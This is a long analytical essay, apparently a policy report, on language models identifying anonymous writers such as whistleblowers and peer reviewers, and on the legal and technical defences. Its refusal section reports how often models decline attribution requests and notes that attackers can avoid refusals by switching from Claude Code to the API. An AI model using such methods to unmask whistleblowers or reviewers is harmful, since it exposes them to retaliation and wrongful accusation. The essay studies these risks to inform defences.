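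As described, this method doesn't compare writing styles. It would work equally well on an article in which the journalist chose every word.

### Which experiments apply to an employer's search

Nobody appears to have published a test of how often a language model can pick the source of a disclosure, real or simulated, from a list of employees. Zhang and Zhang mention whistleblower forums among the places where people could lose their anonymity, and tested their tournament method on real workplace emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. However, their task was to match emails with other emails. An employer would have to match a formal complaint with casual messages, which is probably harder because people write differently to a regulator than to a colleague.

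The experiments with short candidate lists are the most relevant. Nanavati and colleagues' software usually picked the right reviewer from 16 graduate students. An employer's list may be about as short, and the employer will often have far more text from each person.

Desai and colleagues report high success rates for models working from memory, but these carry over only to employees who write a lot in public. Some AI company staff post regularly on forums under their own names, and a model might recognise one of them from a disclosure without any help from the employer.

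The web-search experiments apply indirectly, because an employer can check the facts in a disclosure against its own records as well as public pages. Those records cover every employee and include details that are not on the web, such as who attended a meeting or complained about a test. Such details will probably identify more whistleblowers than writing style does, although no experiment has compared the two.

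A leaked file can also identify a whistleblower, because office documents, like the PDFs of some research papers, can store a person's name in their hidden data.

### An example with forty suspects

In this invented example, forty employees have access to a document about a failed safety test. One of them sends a regulator an anonymous account of the test, and the employer obtains the text. A model compares it with all forty people's emails, and half the time it ranks the true source first.

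Before the model runs, the 40 suspects are equally likely to be the whistleblower, so the entropy is log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. Afterwards, one person has a 50% probability and the other 39 share the rest, at about 1.3% each. The entropy falls to 3.6 bits, the same as for 12 or 13 equally likely suspects.

If the employer always accuses the model's first choice, it will accuse the right person in 50 of 100 such cases and an innocent colleague in the other 50. If the employer picked names at random, it would be right in two or three.

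Access logs change this considerably. Suppose they show that only eight of the forty, including the source, opened the document before the disclosure. The employer can now clear the model's first choice if that person never opened it. This check never clears the source, but it clears any wrongly chosen colleague who isn't one of the other seven who opened the document. If the model's mistakes fall evenly on all 39 innocent people, a wrongly chosen colleague stays under suspicion in about 9 of the 50 cases (50 × 7/39).

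A second disclosure can have a similar effect. Suppose it draws on a different document, and only four people had access to both.

| Evidence besides the model | Suspects left | First choice still a suspect, per 100 cases | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Logs showing who opened the document | 8 | 59 | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| Second document | 4 | 54 | 50 | 4 | 93% |

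The employer's records removed most of the model's mistakes in the last row, but the model itself is no better there than in the first. The logs alone would remove 2.3 bits of uncertainty, and the model alone would remove 1.7.

These figures depend on generous assumptions. The people who opened the document probably work on the same project, so they share vocabulary and concerns, and the model is more likely to confuse them with each other. If all the model's wrong choices were among the eight people who opened it, checking the logs would rule out none of those choices and precision would stay at 50%.

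The list may also be incomplete, because someone on it could have forwarded the document or described it to someone else. If the source is missing from the list of forty in 20 cases out of 100, the model's first choice is right in only 40. If two different people made the two disclosures, the four who had access to both documents may all be innocent, even though the employer thinks it has almost solved the case.

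### Confident mistakes and deliberate imitation

An employer can act on a name without telling anyone why. It might search the person's laptop, leave them off a project or find a reason not to renew their contract. It can look for more evidence first, but that will not always clear an innocent person. In the example, eight people opened the document, so if a model names any of the seven innocent ones, that person's log entry will look incriminating.

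A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether it has identified a whistleblower correctly. Fable 5.2's more confident answers were mostly right on public texts, but many of the writers were already familiar to it. If the source is unfamiliar, the model will probably be wrong but may still sound confident. Chatbots sometimes mistook Kelsey Piper for other well-known online writers. Similarly, a model might attribute a disclosure to an employee who blogs about safety when it came from a colleague who never posts. Giving the model every employee's emails should reduce this bias, but nobody seems to have tested this.

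Someone could also frame a colleague by imitating their writing, as with a forged review. Opus 5.5's imitations of Reddit users rarely worked unless it already recognised their writing, but a co-worker with a folder of someone's emails would not need that person to be famous. Software built to check authorship may be harder to fool. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* reports that prompted imitations did not get past such methods.

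A whistleblower can unintentionally shift suspicion to someone else by disguising their writing. Ma and colleagues' rewriting method favours versions that resemble other people's writing. This mostly adds confusion in a collection of thousands of blogs, but in a group of forty people, the text may resemble the writing of a colleague, who could lose their job.

### What the law protects

Disguise would matter less if employers could not punish the whistleblowers they identified. The laws that apply to AI company staff mostly ban such retaliation. Some also restrict who may learn a whistleblower's name, but few stop an employer from trying to work out who the whistleblower is.

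The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, a law adopted in September 2025, forbids companies that train the most powerful AI models from retaliating against "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

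Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. This helps stop managers from burying a complaint, but it also gives more people a text they could paste into a chatbot.

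LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify an internal whistleblower, and that they can probably succeed. The danger is greater if a company opens its internal reporting channel only to covered employees. For example, reducing the possible users from 3,000 to 60 removes 5.6 bits of anonymity before anyone reads the report.

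LawAI also points out that SB 53 sets no anonymity or confidentiality requirements for the channels for reporting to outside authorities. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Attorney General's annual summaries must not compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, but neither rule applies to the employer.

People who use the internal channel need only act in good faith, but SB 53's main ban on retaliation protects them only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. LawAI warns that someone who acts in good faith but lacks reasonable cause has no claim under that ban if the company identifies and punishes them.

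The European Union's whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), goes further on confidentiality. Staff who handle a report may not reveal the whistleblower's identity to unauthorised people without explicit consent, except where the law requires it for an investigation or court case. The same rule covers any information from which someone could "directly or indirectly" deduce that identity.

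If a model can recognise an employee's style, that wording could cover the report's own sentences, since someone could deduce from them who wrote it. On that reading, a compliance officer who passed the text to the security team for analysis would break the rule. But the rule applies only to reports made through internal or official channels, so it does not cover an employer that analyses a news article.

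The directive lets each member state decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified still qualifies for protection against retaliation. If they show that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must justify its action. Under SB 53, by contrast, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the employer's decision.

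A colleague whom a model wrongly names has weaker legal protection. The directive also protects people connected with a whistleblower, such as colleagues, but only someone who made a report can rely on the presumption. In the United States, the main protections in SB 53 and the proposed federal law cover only employees who actually made a disclosure. A wrongly named colleague might have to rely on other employment law.

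**The European AI Office** enforces parts of the EU's AI Act and has had its own reporting channel since late November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The channel is open to people with a professional connection to a company that provides AI, including contractors and shareholders. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office commits to a high standard of confidentiality and has internal procedures to protect whistleblowers' identities.

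According to the law firm Kinstellar, people who report violations of the AI Act have statutory protection against retaliation from 2 August 2026. That protection comes from European law, so an employee in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it against an American employer. Whistleblowers also need to choose the right form, because the European Commission's separate complaints tool for the AI Act requires a name and contact details.

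The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would ban retaliation against current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. A person who won a case could get their job back and double back pay. The bill has no rule on anonymity or confidentiality, and the Labor Department would have to notify the employer of any retaliation complaint.

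The bill went to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025, and Legisletter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows no later progress. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that two senators proposed almost the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote, but it was still only a proposal in late August. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three other bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. SB 53 could therefore remain important even if Congress passed one of them.

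| | Anonymous reporting | Confidentiality | Retaliation | Explicit ban on trying to identify the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | internal channel required at large companies | exempt from public-records requests | banned for covered employees | no |
| EU directive | each country decides | covers the name and indirect clues | banned, with the burden of proof on the employer | no |
| AI Office channel | yes | the office's own commitment | the directive's protection | no |
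| US bill, as introduced | no provision | no provision | would be banned | no |

Japan's amended whistleblower law prohibits companies from trying to identify a whistleblower without just cause, according to an official outline published by Japanese Law Translation. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) gives 1 December 2026 as the date the amendments take effect, so it is too early to know how well the ban works. Its effect will depend largely on what counts as just cause, since a company could say that it was investigating a leak of trade secrets. Private queries to a model would also be hard to detect, although a company's own AI system may keep records that a court could demand.

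### Having someone else restate the facts

A lawyer or journalist can describe the facts in their own words, which removes almost all of the whistleblower's style. This works better than asking a model to rephrase the text, because a person who understands the case can also leave out facts that point to the whistleblower. They can look for a second source too, so that the published account no longer matches what any one employee knew.

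The facts that remain can still lead back to the whistleblower. OpenAI reportedly starts its search from a finished news article. If the article mentions a figure that appeared in only one internal file, everyone who opened that file is a suspect. Direct quotations from a document are riskier still, because they can reveal which version the source had.

Going to a journalist also gives less legal protection. Neither SB 53's main ban on retaliation nor the US bill lists the press as a permitted recipient. The European Union directive protects public disclosure only under certain conditions, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Some countries have separate rules for disclosures to the press.

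### Structured forms

A reporting channel could replace most free text with menus and short fields for the type of problem, the system involved and the approximate date. This would leave a model little writing style to analyse. No published study appears to have tested how much anonymity this format would preserve.

The form's questions would matter as much as its format. Suppose forty people knew about a failed test, but only six attended the meeting where a manager decided to hide it. Asking for the date and place of that meeting could reduce the suspects from forty to six, a loss of 2.7 bits of anonymity, while asking only for the quarter in which it happened might not. But investigators may need the exact date to find the evidence, so the form could have a separate field for it, visible only to those who need it.

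Follow-up questions can make an anonymous whistleblower easier to identify. The AI Office's inbox lets investigators ask for missing details, which makes an anonymous report much more useful. But every free-text answer gives a model more writing to compare, and may include details that few people know.

### Sanitising tools

Text-sanitising software removes or generalises identifying details before a whistleblower sends a report. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) presents a semi-automated tool designed specifically for this purpose. Most other work on sanitising covers different kinds of text, and its results don't transfer easily to an employer's search for the whistleblower.

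Tools that only remove names and similar identifiers offer the least protection. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found that Microsoft's Azure tool failed to protect 74% of the information in MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. That is a share of information, so it does not mean that an attacker could identify 74% of whistleblowers. Adding differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what a text can reveal about any one person, reduced the risk but made the text much less useful.

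*Textwash* (2022) reports a more optimistic result for open-source anonymisation software of the same name. Its anonymised descriptions of people did not reveal who they were, unless the person was very famous and a reader could combine small details with public knowledge. But managers have similar background knowledge about their employees. They know which projects each person worked on, when they were on leave and what they argued about.

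*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) tests whether a model can match sanitised texts to people, using background information about each person. One way of replacing details made matching harder than deleting them did. The paper also warns that visible deletions and placeholders can attract attackers, because they show that a document is sensitive.

Its tests do not assume that an attacker has the complete original documents, since such an attacker would have no reason to identify people from the sanitised copies. That reasoning doesn't hold for a leak, because the employer often owns the original document and still wants to know who passed it on. The employer can compare the sanitised copy with the original, restore the missing details and check who had access, so sanitising the document may hide very little.

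A sanitising tool is more useful for the whistleblower's own account of events, provided the employer can't see the draft. Running the tool on a work laptop may leave a copy in the company's logs. If staff at an AI company use a chatbot to rewrite the account, the chatbot may belong to the company they are reporting.

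## What models refuse and what they should refuse

The same chatbot can help a whistleblower reword a complaint or help an employer trace it. What it will do depends partly on which requests its developer has trained it to refuse, and so far those are few. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to say who wrote a text less than 2% of the time, and that the other models in the main experiments refused even less often.

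The two Claude models sometimes replied without naming anyone, for instance by answering "anonymous". If these replies count too, Fable named nobody for 6.9% of texts and Opus for 6.0%. But most of these replies indicated only that the model couldn't identify the writer. Of Fable's 162 written replies that named nobody, only 50 mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person.

Anthropic's filters also blocked a few answers, nearly all of them about journal reviews. These blocks may have had little to do with anonymity. In a follow-up test on 500 reviews, the number blocked stayed between 13 and 16 however the question was worded. Rewording the question would presumably affect a filter against unmasking people, so the blocks may have come from a filter against dangerous biology that was triggered by the reviews themselves.

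The same doubt applies to the refusals in another peer-review experiment. Wang and Luo used Opus 5.5 in ECHO, their method for matching a review to the reviewer's own paper, and it declined 551 of 5,957 comparisons (9.2%). They attribute this to the model's safety guard. All the refusals came from 42 of the 298 reviews, and within those 42 the model declined about two thirds of the comparisons. If it had declined 9.2% of comparisons at random, about 255 reviews would have had at least one refusal. Something in those 42 reviews therefore triggered the refusals, possibly the subject matter, since F1000 publishes a lot of biomedical research.

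### The same model refuses more in one product than in another

For the follow-up test, Desai and colleagues gave Fable 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments. They asked either the detailed question from their main experiments or a one-line question. They sent each question through Anthropic's API and through Claude Code, after replacing Claude Code's standing instructions with their own and switching off its tools.

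| Texts | Question | Route | Right name | Wrong name | Refused | Couldn't tell | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | detailed | API | 134 | 308 | 14 | 28 | 16 |
| Reviews | detailed | Claude Code | 97 | 87 | 268 | 32 | 16 |
| Reviews | one line | API | 128 | 166 | 22 | 168 | 16 |
| Reviews | one line | Claude Code | 47 | 17 | 205 | 218 | 13 |
| Reddit | detailed | API | 181 | 299 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
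| Reddit | detailed | Claude Code | 145 | 146 | 199 | 9 | 1 |
| Reddit | one line | API | 157 | 139 | 77 | 126 | 1 |
| Reddit | one line | Claude Code | 22 | 12 | 443 | 23 | 0 |

Fable refused 3% of the detailed questions about reviews through the API and 54% through Claude Code. The model, the texts and the instructions were the same, so the reason is unclear. Desai and colleagues take the gap as evidence that developers can already make their models refuse more often. This difference also means that an attacker can avoid most refusals by using the API instead of Claude Code.

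Opus 5.5 sorted the 1,244 refusals from all eight runs by the reasons they gave, and one refusal could give several. About 83% mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person, 19% the writer's anonymity and 14% privacy. Only 33 refusals cited a policy.

A model that refuses when it is unsure, mainly to avoid mistakes, will still expose the reviewers it recognises best. For the detailed question about reviews, moving from the API to Claude Code removed 72% of the wrong names but only 28% of the right ones. That is good for the researchers whom Fable would have wrongly named. But the share of names that were right rose from 30% to 53%, so an angry author who does get a name has more reason to believe it.

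A refusal can also reveal information about the reviewer. Suppose a model answers "I can't tell" when it doesn't recognise the reviewer and "I won't say" when it does. If 400 people could have written a review and the model would recognise 100 of them, "I won't say" narrows the candidates to those 100, which removes two bits of the reviewer's anonymity. To avoid this, the model would have to use the same words in both cases.

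### What OpenAI's written rules imply

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

None of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec is specifically about privacy, so a model has to consider an anonymous reviewer's interests under harm minimisation or care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms. Blind review is a professional norm, which gives a model a reason to refuse when a rejected author asks it to identify a reviewer. But OpenAI calls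 faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and the author's intent is clear. The values alone don't determine how a model should weigh that intent against the norm of blind review.

Earlier versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* apply only loosely to identifying reviewers. A 2025 version commits the company to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI", which most naturally means the privacy of the person using the model. A reviewer whose text someone else pastes into a chatbot isn't interacting with it. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, which announced another earlier version, said that a model should never give detailed instructions for "violating personal privacy". A model that names a reviewer violates the reviewer's privacy itself, without giving anyone instructions.

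Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Attribution is a difficult case because a scholar and a harasser can send the same request.

The Model Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". GPT-6.1 Sol came out before the new version of the spec, so its low refusal rate can't show how OpenAI's models will apply the new values.

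### Reasons to refuse, and the uses a refusal would block

The harm of unmasking a reviewer is hard to undo, because a venue can't make an author forget who recommended rejection. The reviewer also has no say, since someone else agreed to the chatbot's terms. Wrong answers hurt people too, and they are common when a model has to guess. In the test above, Fable named 308 wrong people for 500 reviews.

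Refusals also restore some of the effort it used to take to identify someone, which helped protect anonymity. A reviewer who is curious about a paper's authors may give up when a chatbot refuses, but someone who wants revenge will try another model. Refusals therefore probably protect authors, who mostly face curiosity, more than reviewers, who can be harmed by a single hostile author.

Against this stand several uses that most people would want to allow:

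- Historians try to settle who wrote old unsigned texts, such as the disputed Federalist essays.
- An editor may suspect that one person is writing favourable reviews under several names.
- Someone who receives anonymous threats may want to know whether they come from a former colleague.
- A reviewer may want to find out, before submitting a review, whether a model would recognise them.

Most of these people only need a model to compare texts, not to identify an author without any candidates. The editor needs to know whether two texts have the same author, and the person receiving threats usually has a suspect in mind. But an employer could also find a whistleblower by comparing a text with writing by a list of suspects, so allowing comparisons and forbidding only open-ended guesses would not prevent that misuse.

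A refusal harms the editor and the target of threats less than it seems, though. In a serious investigation, a chatbot is mainly an easy way to get a lead. An accusation of fraud or harassment needs better evidence than a chatbot's output, and an investigator can use specialised software whose error rate on similar texts is known.

Refusals do more harm to people checking their own exposure. Desai and colleagues think that most people who write anonymously don't know a model can identify them from one text. If the chatbot on a reviewer's phone refuses to guess who wrote the review, the reviewer may conclude that the review is safe to submit, when the paper's author could still get the reviewer's name another way.

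Any rule must also let people ask the related question of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In May 2026, after people accused a short story's author of using AI, the magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written it. The story later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and its author was cleared. Conferences that ban AI-written reviews need to ask the same question, and a filter that blocks every question about authorship would stop them.

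### Three rules applied to four requests

A developer could have its models refuse all attribution, refuse when the context looks harmful, or answer in general but never name a private person. The table shows what each rule would do with the same four requests.

| Request | Refuse all attribution | Refuse by context | Never name private people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rejected author pastes a review | refuses | refuses if it sees that the review is confidential | depends on whether the reviewer counts as private |
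| An employer pastes an anonymous complaint | refuses | depends on the employer's explanation | gives no name, but may point to a matching sample |
| A scholar pastes an unsigned eighteenth-century pamphlet | refuses for no good reason | answers | answers |
| A writer pastes their own draft | refuses and leaves the writer uninformed | can't confirm whose draft it is | gives no name, so the writer learns little |

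**The rejected author.** Refusing by context should work fairly well here because reviews are easy to recognize. When Desai and colleagues sorted models' explanations for their ICML answers, one of the most common observations was that the text was a peer review. A model that recognizes a review can treat the writer's name as confidential without any information about the user. It would sometimes refuse to discuss a signed review, but in that case the user can already see the reviewer's name.

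The rule about private people could fail badly for peer review. Models mostly recognise people with a long public record, and a developer might well class a famous professor as a public figure. The rule would then not protect many of the reviewers a model can name. A safer test would be whether the writer withheld their name from this text, however well known they are.

Withholding a reviewer's name isn't enough if the model then describes the reviewer, because a description such as "a British specialist in long-run wellbeing data" may fit only two or three people.

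Context helps much less when an employer asks who wrote an anonymous complaint, because the model can't check the employer's reason for asking. An employer that wants to punish a whistleblower can claim to be investigating threats against staff, the same reason a genuine investigator would give. A ban on naming private people does little when the employer supplies the writing samples, because the model can answer that the complaint most resembles sample 17, and the employer knows who wrote that sample.

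A model could look at the complaint itself. If the complaint alleges a safety violation and contains no threat, there is rarely a good reason to help the accused organisation find out who wrote it. This test would miss exceptions such as malicious false reports, but a regulator or court can deal with those under rules that also protect the person who complained.

A model can safely help a scholar identify who wrote an old anonymous pamphlet, since everyone involved died long ago. Spelling, vocabulary and subject usually show how old a text is. Someone could rewrite a modern complaint in old-fashioned prose, but that would remove much of the style the model needs to recognise the writer. A complete ban would block this harmless use for no benefit.

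A reviewer may ask a model whether a draft review gives away their identity. If the model accepts any user's claim to have written the review, a rejected author can make the same claim to find out who the reviewer is. Asking for the user's name first doesn't solve the problem, because the author could enter a suspected reviewer's name and the model's reply would confirm or weaken the suspicion.

A developer could offer a separate check for people who have proved their identity. The software would privately compare the model's guess with the name on the account and report only whether they match. Anyone who pasted another person's review would get "no match" and learn nothing about who wrote it.

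More simply, people can ask a model to rate its familiarity with their name, which requires no anonymous text. This familiarity predicts whether the model can recognise their writing. A high rating is a reason to be careful, but even if the rating is low, other models may still recognise their writing.

Models should probably refuse by default to identify living people who withheld their names. A separate check could let writers test whether their own text identifies them. Models could still help with historical work and questions about whether an AI wrote a text. The few investigations with a strong case for identifying someone could go through vetted accounts, which would at least give the developer a record of who asked.

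### How far a refusal can hold

Even a well-chosen rule covers only requests that look like attribution. An editor might ask a model which methods a reviewer seems to know, or whether two reports make the same argument. A model that refused such questions would be useless for much academic work, but the answers also narrow down who the reviewer is. ECHO's first stage, which has no chatbot that could refuse, put the right paper in its top ten for 58.7% of reviews.

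A refusal by one company also has limited effect while its competitors answer. If Anthropic's models had refused every request about the ICML reviews, an attacker could have turned to Gemini 4 Argon and been right 38% of the time instead of 55%. If Google's and OpenAI's models had refused as well, the attacker would have had only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was right 5% of the time.

In November 2026, refusals by three companies could have removed most of the danger from this kind of query. This holds only while open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, remain far behind those companies' models. Anyone who has an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, and no company can withdraw it.

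The gap is probably smaller than it appears from those figures. Desai and colleagues asked only one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to name people, and it was the weakest of four open-weight models in their separate test of whether a text's prose and ideas came from a person or an AI. Wang and Luo had an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, compare each review with every candidate paper. It ranked the right paper first for 7.0% of reviews, compared with 18.5% for GPT-6 Luna. But Qwen3-32B is small and dates from 2025, so its result is weak evidence about the best open-weight models now. In Wen and Li's experiment with invented interviews, three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search.

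The test of human and AI writing gives a rough idea of how long the gap between open-weight and closed models may last. In 2026, the best closed models judged both the prose and the ideas correctly for 91% of texts, while the best open-weight model in the study, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did so for 63%. GPT-5.2, a closed model from 2025, scored 59%, so open-weight models were about a year behind. If naming people follows the same pattern, an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2 around the end of 2027.

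This guess is based on one other skill, and it could be wrong in either direction. Naming people takes a lot of stored knowledge, which smaller models have less room for. But anyone who trains a model can get most of the papers and forum posts that make people recognisable.

A year or two of protection helps authors much more than it helps reviewers. Refusals that hold during 2027 would protect most papers submitted that year until the venue decides, but a review written in 2027 will still exist when open-weight models become as capable as the models that refused.

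### Monitoring accounts

Developers can look for attacks across many requests instead of judging each one alone. ECHO sends about 20 nearly identical comparisons for each review, and Zhang and Zhang's tournament sends about 1,240 requests for each target. A developer could notice either pattern and suspend the account.

An author who pastes in one review and asks one question leaves no such pattern. Monitoring is therefore better at stopping someone from unmasking a whole conference's reviewers than at protecting one reviewer from an angry author. It also works only where the company can see the requests. Some hosts of open-weight models promise to keep no data, and Desai and colleagues chose such hosts for DeepSeek to protect the reviews they were testing.

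Monitoring creates its own privacy risks. A whistleblower who checks whether a model can identify them from a draft would trigger the same alarm as an employer trying to find out who wrote it, and the company running the model might then store the draft for a person to inspect. If the whistleblower works for that company, the alarm could expose them. A system that counts suspicious requests and quickly deletes the texts would be less dangerous, though it would leave less evidence for investigating an attack.

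### Testing models before release

A developer could measure how many people a new model can identify before releasing it, and could easily afford to. Desai and colleagues estimate that their experiments on naming people cost about $2,700, excluding a few side experiments. They also told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing, so both companies know how such a test works.

The reviews used for testing would have to stay private, or later models might learn who wrote them in training. Other venues could have one former organiser run all the tests, as in the ICML 2020 arrangement, but use reviews whose writers had consented and give the developer only the totals.

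The results should include accuracy with and without refusals for every way customers can access the model. Testing only the chat app could make a model look safe when it answers almost everything through the API. Accuracy without refusals matters most for old reviews, because it shows how well the model could identify people if somebody got past its rules.

Before training a model, developers could also replace each username in forum archives with a random label that changes from post to post. The model would still learn from the discussions but would have less chance to connect a way of writing with an account. Removing names from research papers would be harder to justify, because a good research assistant needs to know who wrote what. Hiding names also wouldn't affect a model's ability to match two texts by the same person. Nobody seems to have measured how much protection random labels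 would give, but a developer could find out by training two small models, one with the real usernames and one without.
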